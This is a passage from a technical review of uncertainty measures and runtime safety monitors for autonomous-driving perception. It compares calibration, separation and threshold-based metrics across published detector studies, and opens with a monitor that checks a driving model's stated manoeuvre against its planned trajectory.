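Some newer driving models take in camera images and output a trajectory without a separate list of detections, so a monitor has no box, class or confidence score to check. Some of these models also output a sentence explaining the manoeuvre, such as "change lane to the left because of slower traffic ahead". *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examines whether a monitor can use that sentence.

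One study collected 150 pairs, each with a sentence stating a manoeuvre and a planned trajectory, from Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters that plans 6.4 seconds ahead. Human annotators judged a third of the sentences unreliable, usually because they referred to something that was not there. One sentence, for example, cited a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Of the 100 pairs with reliable sentences, 26 had a trajectory that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74.

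The monitor gives the sentence and the trajectory to another language model, which checks whether they match. Raw coordinates were misleading on bends. In one case the sentence described a small move to the left, but the trajectory ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The road curved right, and the car had moved left relative to its lane. Yu and colleagues therefore added the distance from the lane's centre, which they calculated from a detailed map. They also tested monitors that do not use the sentence.

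| Monitor | Unsafe trajectories flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe ones) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence and lane position, best judge | 7 | 18 |
| Sentence and lane position, worst judge | 7 | 38 |
| Sentence and raw coordinates, best judge | 5 | 28 |
| Alarm if another road user is within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 |
| Alarm if the camera image looks unusual | 3 | 16 |

With the best judge, the monitor lets through two of the nine unsafe trajectories and 80% of the safe ones. It would therefore trigger a needless fallback for one safe plan in five, and a model of this kind may be queried ten times a second. Nine unsafe trajectories is also a very small sample. On a separate set of 15, the monitor flagged between 7 and 10, depending on the judge.

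The test covered only the pairs whose sentences the annotators had found reliable. The full set of 150 pairs had 17 unsafe trajectories, 8 of them among the 50 pairs with unreliable sentences. A car has no annotator to remove unreliable sentences, and a trajectory that correctly follows a false description of the road will pass the check.

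## How to measure whether uncertainty is usable

Suppose two traffic-sign detectors, A and B, each output 1,000 detections on the same test drive. Each has a monitor that rejects every detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 950 | 920 |
| Wrong detections | 50 | 80 |
| Correct detections rejected | 50 | 46 |
| Wrong detections rejected | 10 | 72 |
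| Detections accepted | 940 | 882 |
| Wrong among the accepted | 40 (4.3%) | 8 (0.9%) |
| Retention | 94.7% | 95.0% |

Detector A makes fewer mistakes than detector B, but A's monitor catches only a fifth of its detector's mistakes, while B's catches nine out of ten. A car that acts on the accepted detections gets five times as many wrong signs from A. The less accurate detector, B, is therefore safer when used with its monitor, provided that both detectors miss equally many signs and their mistakes are equally dangerous. The table has no data on either condition.

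Four properties are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often the detector is right before the monitor acts. Calibration is whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Separation is whether wrong detections get higher uncertainty than correct ones. Usability depends directly only on the fourth property, performance at a threshold, which is what the monitor accepts and rejects at the setting it actually uses.

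Published error rates for monitors also use different denominators. A's 40 false acceptances are 4.3% of the accepted detections, 4.0% of all detections and 80% of the wrong ones. The designer can use the first figure, the false acceptance proportion, to judge how far the planner can trust a detection that reaches it. This proportion means little without retention, and it is imprecise when errors are few. With 8 errors in 882 accepted detections, B's true proportion could plausibly be anywhere between 0.4% and 1.8%, even if engineers chose the threshold on separate data, as they should.

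### Calibration error

To measure calibration, testers sort outputs into bins by confidence score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its outputs that are right. For a classifier, the result is the expected calibration error. The version for detectors, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), uses precision:

D-ECE = Σ (n_j / n) × |average score in bin j − precision in bin j|,

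where n_j is the number of detections in bin j and n the total. Suppose 800 detections have an average score of 0.95 and 90% of them are correct, while another 200 have an average score of 0.60 and 70% are correct. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, which papers often write as 6. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so dangerous overconfidence and harmless underconfidence count the same.

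A detector can have a calibration error of zero and still be useless to a monitor. If A gave every detection a score of 0.95, the score would match its precision exactly, but no threshold could separate the 50 wrong detections from the rest. Calibration error may also fail to distinguish the good monitor in the example from the poor one, because it would be zero for both if their uncertainties matched their error rates. Those rates are 4.3% for A's accepted detections and 16.7% (10 of 60) for its rejected ones, compared with 0.9% and 61% (72 of 118) for B.

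Errors can cancel within a bin too. If 100 stop signs and 100 speed limit signs all score 0.8, and the detector is right about every stop sign but only 60% of the speed limit signs, the bin's precision is 80% and its calibration error is zero. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) recommends assessing each class individually.

Calibration and accuracy vary independently in real detectors. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, recalibrated a detector on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs. They used isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve from the original scores to the observed frequencies. Like temperature scaling, it never reverses the order of two scores, though it can make them equal. D-ECE fell from 12.8 to 1.3, while average precision stayed at 44.1%. When they fitted the curve to images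 from a different dataset, D-ECE was 14.2, worse than with no recalibration.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, the mean squared error of the stated probabilities, combines several properties in one number. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to take it apart in 1973. For detections grouped by their uncertainty u_k, with an error rate r_k in each group and r overall,

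Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(u_k − r_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(r_k − r)² + r(1 − r).

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, is large when the groups have very different error rates, which is what a monitor needs. The last term depends only on how often the detector is wrong. With the calibrated uncertainties above, the two detectors score as follows.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
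|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0009 | 0.0376 |
| Error-rate term r(1 − r) | 0.0475 | 0.0736 |
| Brier score | 0.0466 | 0.0360 |

B gets the better (lower) score because its high resolution outweighs its higher error rate. But a sufficiently accurate detector gets a good score even with no resolution. Suppose detector C is correct 980 times out of 1,000 and gives every detection an uncertainty of 0.02. Its Brier score is 0.0196, much better than B's, but its monitor can only accept every detection, including the 20 wrong signs, or reject them all. With the monitors running, the false acceptance proportion is 2.0% for C and 0.9% for B.

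The score also barely changes across the low uncertainties where a strict monitor sets its threshold. A wrong detection with an uncertainty of 0.001 adds 0.998 to the sum of squares, and one with 0.01 adds 0.980. A monitor with a threshold of 0.005 accepts the first and rejects the second.

### Separation and AUROC

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. In the example, each monitor has only two uncertainty levels, high and low. For B, the probability that the wrong detection is high and the correct one is low is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The probability of a tie is 0.14, so AUROC is 0.855 + 0.14/2 ≈ 0.93. For A it is 0.57, barely better than chance.

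AUROC compares one wrong detection with one correct one, so it does not depend on how common wrong detections are. Suppose that in heavy rain 300 of B's 1,000 detections are wrong instead of 80, and the monitor still rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. AUROC remains 0.93, but the monitor accepts 30 wrong detections and 665 correct ones. The false acceptance proportion therefore rises from 0.9% to 4.3%, as high as A's on the original drive.

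AUROC also averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no car could use. Suppose two uncertainty estimates cover B's 920 correct and 80 wrong detections. With the first, 75 wrong detections have higher uncertainty than every correct one, but the other five have lower uncertainty than every correct one. AUROC is 75/80 = 0.94, yet any threshold that accepts correct detections also accepts those five, so the false acceptance proportion can't fall below 0.5%. With the second, all 80 wrong detections have higher uncertainty than 80% of the correct ones and lower uncertainty than the other 20%. AUROC is only 0.80, but a threshold just below the wrong detections' uncertainty rejects them all and keeps 736 correct ones. If the false acceptance limit is 0.1% and the car can drive with 80% of correct detections retained, only the estimate with the lower AUROC is usable.

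In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) likewise consider area-under-curve measures unsuitable for accept-or-reject decisions. To set the threshold at which their detectors reject a whole image as unfamiliar, they use the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of unfamiliar images rejected and the share of familiar images accepted. A threshold that rejects every image scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, which gives a harmonic mean of zero, whereas the ordinary mean would be 50%.

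A curve can show the results at each threshold, which AUROC averages into one number. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) plots two shares of all inputs against each other: the remaining error rate, which is the share with accepted wrong outputs, and the remaining accuracy rate, which is the share with accepted correct outputs. For B these are 0.8% and 87.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a threshold could reduce the remaining error from almost 12% to 2%, but the remaining accuracy would then be 75%. The system would send 23% of its inputs to the fallback, and 2.6% of the accepted outputs would still be wrong.

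The same experiment gives some evidence that good calibration is not required for a good threshold. Deep ensembles did best on CIFAR-10. Learned confidence, in which the network has an extra output trained to estimate its own reliability, came second, even though that output was often low for correct answers. Monte Carlo dropout was better calibrated at high confidence but had a worse trade-off between error and accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because learned confidence used a larger network than the other methods. On German traffic signs, the ordinary confidence score came close to dropout and learned confidence over much of the curve, but its curve ended early, and thresholds on the other methods could reduce the remaining error further.

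### Judging a detector at its operating threshold

Before any monitor acts, a deployed detector discards detections whose confidence is below its operating threshold. Average precision doesn't help choose this threshold, because average precision is highest when the detector discards nothing. Oksuz and colleagues note that benchmarks keep up to 100 detections per image, although the COCO validation images contain 7.3 objects on average. One detector they examined, ATSS, output 86.4 detections per image.

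Surplus detections distort calibration measures. In one experiment, Oksuz and colleagues filled each image with one-pixel dummy detections that had a score of 0. A score of 0 is perfectly calibrated for a box that matches no object, so the calibration error fell, while average precision did not change. For example, adding 90 dummies to ten real detections with an average gap of 0.2 would reduce the error from 0.2 to 0.02 without improving the detector.

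Both research groups therefore evaluate only the detections above the operating threshold, and choose that threshold with the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP):

LRP = [wrong + missed + Σ (1 − IoU)/(1 − τ)] / (wrong + missed + correct),

where the sum covers the correct detections and τ is the IoU needed to count as correct. Take 100 real signs, of which the detector finds 80 with an IoU of 0.8 and misses 20, and add 10 wrong detections. With τ = 0.5, each correct box contributes 0.4, and LRP is (10 + 20 + 32) / 110 = 0.56. A low threshold raises the first term and a high one the second, so there is a best value in between. On COCO it was about 0.3 for ATSS and 0.7 for Faster R-CNN, another common detector. Each then output about six detections per image.

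When all detectors are compared at the same confidence threshold, the choice of threshold can change which one ranks best. Kuzucu and colleagues found that researchers usually compute D-ECE on detections scoring above 0.3 but average precision on the 100 highest-scoring ones, so the two figures describe different sets of detections. Cal-DETR, a detector trained for good calibration, had the lowest D-ECE at 0.3, but at every other threshold they tried, the ordinary detector with simple temperature scaling had a lower D-ECE than Cal-DETR.

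D-ECE also treats every box above the IoU cut-off as equally good. If two cars have boxes with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48 and the cut-off is 0.5, the ideal scores under D-ECE are 1 and 0. Oksuz and colleagues introduced the localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE), which compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. Kuzucu and colleagues removed the cut-off in their version, LaECE₀, which makes the two ideal scores 0.74 and 0.48. The score then carries information about position, but it is no longer the probability that the box is correct. A monitor should respond very differently to a set of boxes that all have an IoU of 0.6 than to a set where 60% are perfect and 40% contain nothing, yet both sets have an average IoU of 0.6.

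On driving images, recalibration again improved calibration but not detection. Oksuz and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on one driving dataset and tested it on 45,000 images from another, BDD100K. Recalibration cut the calibration error (LaECE) from 26.5 to 9.8 but left the detection error (LRP) at 73.5. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites the same study as finding that, at its operating threshold, the detector missed 58.1% of the objects and 13.2% of its detections were wrong. Calibration errors leave out the missed objects because those objects have no score. When Oksuz and colleagues corrupted the images with fog, blur or noise, LaECE improved from 9.5 to 7.2, although LRP worsened from 73.1 to 83.0. The detector was allowed to reject the most heavily corrupted images, which may explain part of the improvement.

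Kuzucu and colleagues ran a similar test with the D-DETR detector on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and on a copy with artificial fog. They fitted the correction to clear images only. The table adds a stricter measure, LaACE₀, the average gap between each detection's score and its IoU. Lower is better in every row.

| | Clear, original scores | Clear, recalibrated | Fog, original scores | Fog, recalibrated |
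|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaECE₀ (averages per bin) | 20.3 | 9.0 | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| LaACE₀ (single detections) | 26.0 | 23.7 | 22.3 | 21.2 |
| LRP | 57.2 | 56.8 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Recalibration corrected average confidence almost as well in fog as in clear weather, but detection stayed as poor as before. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as evidence that fog degrades localisation. The LRP figures can't establish that because they combine misplaced boxes, missed objects and false detections, any of which could explain the rise from 57 to 69.

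The middle row matters more for a monitor, because a monitor accepts or rejects one detection at a time and gains little from a correct average. In fog, recalibration nearly halved the error of the bin averages, but the typical gap for a single detection shrank only from 22.3 to 21.2 points. Good and bad boxes within a bin still have similar scores.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

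The measures so far describe the uncertainty estimate or the detector. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures of the monitor's effect on the system. Safety gain is the danger that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful function lost to needless rejections. Dario and colleagues simplify them to shares of all inputs, so safety gain and residual hazard add up to the original error rate. In the two-detector example, A's monitor has a safety gain of 1.0%, a residual hazard of 4.0% and an availability cost of 5.0%. The figures for B's monitor are 7.2%, 0.8% and 4.6%.

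In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues applied this to whole images. They counted an image as wrong if it had a false detection or a missed runway, so their count includes missed objects, unlike the detection-level measures. They tested a monitor of the detector's internal features both alone and together with two other monitors, which checked the aircraft's position and the general appearance of the image. The last two rows below are derived from their figures.

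| | No monitor | Internal features | All three monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0 | 0.040 | 0.097 |
| Residual hazard | 0.202 | 0.162 | 0.105 |
| Availability cost | 0 | 0.066 | 0.311 |
| Wrong among accepted images | 20.2% | 18.1% | 17.7% |
| Retention | 100% | 92% | 61% |

The three monitors together removed about half the hazard, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so, and the prediction on an accepted image was almost as likely to be wrong as before. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have produced a safety gain of 0.082, compared with the measured 0.097. The internal-feature monitor made better use of its rejections, since its gain of 0.040 was nearly twice what random rejection at the same rate would give. Residual hazard should therefore always be reported with availability cost, and a comparison with random rejection is a useful check. Dario and colleagues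 consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

Counting every justified rejection as a gain also assumes that the fallback is safe. A speed limit has no safe default, so rejecting some of the 72 errors that B's monitor caught would create a different danger. The original definitions by Guerin and colleagues can represent this because they assign a value to each outcome instead of counting errors. However, testers then have to state their safety assumptions, and the assumptions they choose can change how good a monitor appears.

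### Why an error's weight depends on where the object is

All the measures above count errors equally, although their consequences depend on where the object is. At 50 km/h, a car reaches an object 10 metres ahead in 0.7 seconds. It takes almost six seconds to reach one 80 metres ahead, which at 30 images a second leaves more than 170 further images in which to correct a mistake. Similarly, the car brakes suddenly if it falsely detects a pedestrian in its lane, but not if the false detection is behind a fence.

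Weighting errors by their relevance to safety could reverse the ranking of the two detectors. If only 2 of A's 40 accepted errors concern something in the car's path, while 6 of B's 8 do, A is the safer detector despite having more errors. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, argue that perception requirements should come from an analysis of crash risk. A big pothole, for instance, is relevant to safety, while minor roughness is relevant only to comfort. The specification would then set the detection range and the permitted uncertainty separately for each driving scenario. They give no numerical weights.

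Existing measures account for an object's position, but not in a way that quite matches the danger it poses. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) extends D-ECE by binning detections by box position and size as well as score. This can reveal, for example, that a detector is overconfident about small boxes near the edge of the image. However, five bins for each of the five quantities (score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height) make 3,125 cells, many of which will contain few or no detections.

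In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) count a three-dimensional box as correct if its centre lies within 2 metres of the true one, and its quality score decreases linearly from 1 at no error to 0 at 2 metres. A box that misplaces a cyclist by one metre scores 0.5 whether it puts her in the next lane or further ahead in her own. They also check whether the stated margins for position contain the true position as often as they should, but only for detections that count as correct. This check excludes a box that is 3 metres off with a stated margin of 20 centimetres, which is the kind of error a monitor most needs to catch.

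A weight can also enter the decision itself. Taylor and colleagues define λ as the number of false alarms a designer would accept to avoid one missed object. If a detection has a probability p of being real, keeping it risks a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and dropping it costs λp on average. Keeping it is the better choice when 1 − p ≤ λp, or

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

The rule uses one λ for all objects, but a designer could vary it by location. With λ = 99 for a pedestrian in the car's path, the software would keep any detection with at least a 1% probability of being real. With λ = 1 for something behind a barrier, it would require at least 50%. The rule requires probabilities that are calibrated as well as able to separate real detections from false ones. If detections with a stated probability of 0.5% are real 5% of the time, the software will drop pedestrians it should have kept. A monitor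 that only compares uncertainty with a threshold set on test data does not need calibrated values.

Testers can avoid choosing weights for perception errors by running the whole vehicle in simulation. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes evaluations that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the critical failures it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. An error about something behind a fence therefore counts only if the car reacts to it. The result applies only to the combination of detector, monitor and planner tested. In the simulation by Miao and colleagues, for example, the benefit depended on the steering controller.

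## Whether low uncertainty marks correct detections in tests

To test an uncertainty estimate, researchers run a detector on labelled images, sort its detections into correct and wrong, and check whether the wrong ones have higher uncertainty. The result depends partly on what they count as wrong. For their LiDAR car detector, Patel and Jung count a box as wrong if it contains no object, overlaps a real car too little, duplicates a box already on a car, or is on an object that has another class or no label. The last kind can include real cars that the annotators overlooked. If the detector finds such a car with a score of 0.95, the test counts the detection as a confident mistake, which makes the uncertainty estimate look worse than it is.

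The experiments below use different definitions, datasets and detectors, so their AUROCs can't be ranked against each other. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable.

### The plain confidence score against costlier methods

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least computation is 1 minus the confidence score. *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), a blog post from a project funded by the Austrian programme netidee, compares it with three other methods on YOLO11n, a small model that detects objects in camera images. The three are Monte Carlo dropout, an evidential network, and a method that duplicates parts of the network and measures how much the copies' outputs differ.

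The project trained all versions on mostly clear-weather images from Cityscapes or KITTI, then tested them on Cityscapes images with artificial fog or rain, on BDD100K, and on nuImages, a large set of street images taken from several angles. The plain score did best on all four measures of uncertainty, which included AUROC and the share of wrong detections that a monitor accepts when it keeps 95% of the correct ones. The evidential network came close, while the ensemble and dropout were clearly worse. All versions found objects about equally well, but their speeds differed.

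| Method | Images per second, data-centre graphics card | Images per second, processor only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus confidence | about 750 | 21 |
| Evidential network | slightly fewer | 19 |
| Ensemble | under 600 | 16 |
| Dropout | about 200 | under 7 |

The result is probably due to training, which raises the score on real objects and lowers it on background, and this is close to what the test measures. Disagreement between networks measures how much their outputs differ. If every dropout pass gives a shadow a score of 0.3, the spread is zero, even though the low score correctly indicates that the detection is doubtful.

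The comparison covers only one small detector. Its ensemble was also weaker than a full deep ensemble, because the copies shared the rest of the network and could therefore make the same mistakes. Still, given the result, anyone proposing a method that needs more computation should show that it works better than the score alone. Some recent designs already rely on the score alone. SIGMA, the 2026 system by Chen and colleagues that queries a cloud model, marks an object as possibly unknown when its score falls below a threshold.

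A 2025 experiment by Sahu and colleagues suggests that the detector's score can be improved on. They trained YOLOv8x, a large camera detector, to detect pedestrians, vehicles, barriers and cones in 6,999 images from nuImages, and tested it on 1,484 others. Their method recolours each detected object several times and measures how much the score and the box change. On average, the score's variance was 4.2 times as high for wrong detections as for correct ones, and the variances of the box coordinates were 6 to 11 times as high.

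Those ratios overstate how well the resulting filter works. The table shows the detections that remain after filtering by score alone, and after also filtering by the uncertainty U from recolouring.

| Detections kept | Correct | Wrong | Wrong among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.25 | 3,349 | 938 | 21.9% |
| Score above 0.25 and U below 0.146 | 3,186 | 640 | 16.7% |
| Score above 0.01 | 4,818 | 1,864 | 27.9% |
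| Score above 0.01 and U below 0.146 | 3,719 | 685 | 15.6% |
| Score above 0.01 and U below 0.19 | 4,156 | 908 | 17.9% |

In the second row, the filter keeps 95% of the correct detections but removes only 32% of the wrong ones. A few very unstable detections can greatly raise an average even when most wrong detections are as stable as correct ones.

The strongest evidence for the method is the comparison between the first and last rows. They contain about the same number of wrong detections, but the last has 24% more correct ones. A score's stability under recolouring therefore provides information that its value does not. Measuring how much would require results for other score thresholds, such as 0.4, which might also have reduced the wrong detections from 938 to 640.

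Sahu and colleagues also searched for the best weights on the test images, which favours their method. They don't state how much a box had to overlap a real object to count as correct. The thresholds can't apply to the raw variances, because the weighted sum of the raw variances averages only about 0.02 for wrong detections, so at most 13% of these detections could exceed 0.146. The software must have rescaled the values in a way the paper doesn't describe. Even in the best row, roughly one accepted detection in six is wrong.

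### Uncertainty about the position of the box

A high confidence score doesn't imply an accurate box, so Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues tested the uncertainty of the box itself. They trained an ordinary YOLOv8n and their evidential version, Ev-YOLO, on 6,481 KITTI images. They tested both on another 1,000 KITTI images, on the driving dataset nuScenes, and on MUSES, which has severe weather. They counted only cars and pedestrians, and considered a detection wrong if its IoU with the true box was below 0.5.

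For both networks, the uncertainty was the entropy of the distributions that give the positions of the box edges. For Ev-YOLO, the researchers also tested the lack of evidence as an indicator.

| | KITTI | nuScenes | MUSES |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP, ordinary YOLOv8n | 91.0% | 17.8% | 6.1% |
| mAP, Ev-YOLO | 86.3% | 17.3% | 6.7% |
| AUROC, ordinary YOLOv8n, entropy | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| AUROC, Ev-YOLO, entropy | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
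| AUROC, Ev-YOLO, lack of evidence | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Evidential training clearly improved the separation of correct from incorrect detections. The amount of evidence, the method's distinctive output, did slightly worse than the entropy from the same network, so the benefit seems to come from the changed training. The baseline was the ordinary network's entropy, not its confidence score. Many badly placed boxes probably also have low scores, so it is unclear whether an AUROC of 0.94 is better than what 1 minus the score would achieve.

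Separation improved on the unfamiliar datasets for both networks, and on nuScenes it rose by 9 points for the ordinary network and 4 for Ev-YOLO. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues emphasise this improvement, but a simpler explanation is that the networks made different kinds of mistakes on these datasets. On KITTI, a wrong box may fall just short of the required overlap, while in a snowstorm more of the wrong boxes may contain no object, which makes them easier to recognise as wrong.

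Since AUROC doesn't depend on how common wrong detections are, even a score of 0.98 doesn't make a failing detector usable. If 900 of 1,000 detections in bad weather were wrong, a monitor that rejected 95% of them and kept 90% of the correct ones would still accept 45 wrong detections and 90 correct ones.

In a further test, the researchers added noise to the KITTI images. The average box uncertainty at the positions of real objects rose steadily as mAP fell. This shows that the estimate responds to poor image quality, but not that it can separate wrong boxes from correct ones within one image. The class uncertainty estimate was less robust and got worse when they corrupted the images.

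Researchers also haven't settled which of the methods that need more computation gives the best box uncertainty. Yang and colleagues tested DETR detectors on Cityscapes, Foggy Cityscapes and COCO. Their query groups did about as well as dropout, and combining the two beat a deep ensemble on some measures with much less computation.

### Setting a threshold under an error budget

A designer who accepts that uncertainty separates detections imperfectly still has to put the threshold somewhere. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, start from the two costs of a threshold. Every wrong detection it accepts is a false detection, and every correct one it rejects becomes a missed object. The total cost would be

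C = C_missed × (number missed) + C_false × (number false).

The harm from either error is hard to quantify, so the designer limits one and lets the software minimise the other. If the car must keep at least 95% of its correct detections, the software uses labelled data to set the uncertainty threshold so that 95% of the correct detections lie at or below it. It then counts the wrong detections above the threshold, which the monitor would remove. Alternatively, the designer can require the monitor to remove 95% of the wrong detections. The software then chooses the highest threshold that does so and counts the correct detections lost.

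The uncertainty in this rule can be a weighted sum of several estimates, with an automatic search to find the weights that work best within the budget. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues used EfficientDet-D0, a compact camera detector, and combined three estimates: the entropy of the class probabilities, a learned margin for the box, and the spread of the box over ten dropout passes. They counted a detection as correct if it had the right class and met the IoU cut-off, and averaged the results over six cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.75.

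| With 95% of correct detections kept | KITTI | BDD100K | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detections removed, all three estimates | 72% | 38% | 46% |
| Wrong detections removed, without dropout | 71% | 38% | 44% |
| Weight of the dropout estimate | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Dropout added almost nothing but raised the time per image from 35 to 190 milliseconds. The detector with only the learned margin took 32 milliseconds. Two later results are consistent with this. In the 2025 YOLO11 comparison, dropout did worse than the plain score. Ries and colleagues, including Kassem Sbeyti, based their 2026 conformal margins on the learned margin and argued against relying on epistemic uncertainty.

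Of the steps used to prepare the learned margin, dividing it by the width or height of the box helped most. A margin of 3 pixels is harmless for a lorry 300 pixels wide, but for a sign 12 pixels wide it is a quarter of the width and can push the IoU below the cut-off. Without this step or calibration, single estimates removed at most 15% of the wrong detections on KITTI and 2% on BDD100K. The paper's claimed gain of 36 to 60 percentage points is over these unprocessed estimates, not over 1 minus the confidence score.

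The percentages in the table don't show how different the datasets are. The threshold removed 7% of all detections on KITTI and 18% on BDD100K. These figures allow a rough estimate of what happens to 1,000 detections.

| Of 1,000 detections | KITTI | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before thresholding | about 30 | about 390 |
| Wrong ones removed | about 22 | about 150 |
| Correct ones removed | about 48 | about 30 |
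| Wrong among those accepted | about 1% | about 30% |

On KITTI, uncertainty separates correct detections from wrong ones well, but the monitor still rejects two correct detections for every wrong one. An accurate detector makes few mistakes, so even a small share of its correct detections outnumbers them. On BDD100K, the monitor rejects five wrong detections for every correct one, but nearly a third of the detections it accepts are still wrong. Only the KITTI result is close to usable by a planner, mostly because the detector is accurate.

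Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues derive a condition for when such an exchange improves the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall. If a threshold removes a share m of the wrong detections and keeps a share i of the correct ones, it must satisfy

(1 − i) × (correct + wrong + missed) ≤ m × wrong.

For KITTI, with i = 0.95 and m = 0.72, the left side is at least 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 and the right side is 0.72 × 30 ≈ 22, so the threshold makes the F1 score worse. In the experiment, the condition held on KITTI only once the required IoU reached 0.8, where many more boxes count as wrong. On BDD100K it held even below 0.5. A designer may still want the KITTI threshold if a false detection is much worse than a missed one, but would have to justify it on those grounds.

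When the researchers required the threshold to keep 98% of correct detections instead of 95%, it caught only about half as many wrong ones on all three datasets. They attribute this to the overlap region, where correct and wrong detections have similar uncertainty. They also fitted the weights and the threshold separately to each dataset, including CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. The figures therefore apply to a threshold set with labels from the same roads on which it is used.

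### Wrong class, poor box or nothing there

The detector experiments mostly put all mistakes into one category, but their settings allow a rough comparison by type.

Changing the required IoU gives the clearest evidence about poorly placed boxes. A detection with an IoU of 0.67 is correct at a cut-off of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75, though its class is the same. Class entropy should therefore matter less at the stricter cut-off. In the experiment by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, it contributed up to 20% at the looser cut-off and at most 8% at the stricter one, while the learned margin was about equally important at both. On KITTI, the class-based estimates also caught steadily fewer wrong detections as the required IoU rose, while the box-based estimates showed no such steady decline. An estimate of the box's own uncertainty is therefore useful for this kind of error, and a learned margin provides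 one with almost no extra computation.

For wrong classes, however, the entropy of the detector's ordinary class outputs was the strongest single estimate on CODA, where such errors were most common. The detector classified 89% of objects correctly on CODA, compared with 94% on BDD100K and 99% on KITTI. Entropy uses the same outputs as the confidence score but takes in the whole distribution. If "50" has a probability of 0.6 and "60" has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If four other classes have 0.1 each, it is 1.77 bits, although the score for "50" is the same. Entropy could therefore mislead a monitor for speed signs, because it is lower when only two numbers are likely, which is the typical mistake with these signs.

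Tests on the driving datasets can't answer that question. BDD100K, for example, labels every traffic sign as one class, so it can't be used to test whether a detector distinguishes a speed limit of 50 from one of 60. The most relevant evidence on reading signs remains the classification experiment by Henne and colleagues, in which the plain score came close to dropout over much of the range but allowed less strict thresholds.

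The plain score should be most useful for catching boxes with nothing in them, since the detector learned that score by telling objects from background. The recolouring test adds some information, at least for vehicles, barriers, cones and pedestrians. None of these methods is likely to help when the detector mistakes a hedge for a car and gives it a high score in every repetition.

### Monitors that judge the image

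A second network can predict from the image whether the detector will be correct, instead of relying on the detector's own estimate of its certainty. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built such a monitor for a network that classifies speed limit signs. They took 4,110 cropped sign images from the German benchmark, of which the classifier got 98% right. They added artificial haze and blur at five levels each, which gave 25 combinations and 102,750 images.

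The classifier's accuracy on each combination determined the label for all images in it. The car may drive normally if accuracy is at least 70%, must limit its speed if it is between 40 and 70%, and must stop or hand over to a person if it is below 40%. The monitor, another neural network, learned to assign images to these three levels and was right for 92% of the test images. Fifteen of the 25 combinations belonged to the first level, so a monitor that always output "normal" would have scored 60%.

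The 92% doesn't measure how many misread signs the monitor catches. Suppose the classifier gets 75% of the signs right in some combination of haze and blur. All the signs in that combination are labelled "normal", so a perfect monitor would accept even the 25% that the classifier misreads. It would also accept the roughly 80 signs that the classifier misreads with no haze or blur. The test was also easy because Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before splitting them, so the same sign could appear in training with one level of haze and in the test with another, and both sets used the same levels.

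A year later, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* tried a related idea on natural images. Its monitor learns rules of the form "if the conditions resemble this example, the detector is unreliable". The conditions are the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness. The study used the YOLOv5x6 detector and images from BDD100K, 6,127 for learning the rules and 2,626 for testing. An error was a missed object, and a hazardous error was a missed car in the area directly ahead.

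The learning step found ten groups of conditions, two of them unreliable: dim city streets on clear nights, and certain overcast streets by day. The researchers excluded these two from the permitted operating conditions, which left 87% of the test images. They used those images to compare the fuzzy rules with ordinary classifiers and with a monitor that raised alarms at random. The table restates their results as shares. If a monitor is no better than chance, the share of errors it catches is about equal to the share of images it flags.

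| Monitor | Images flagged | Images with a missed object caught | Images flagged, hazard test | Hazardous misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44% | 51% | 43% | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 39% | 39% | 38% |
| Decision tree | 40% | 47% | 40% | 23% |
| Neural network | 8% | 7% | 77% | 85% |
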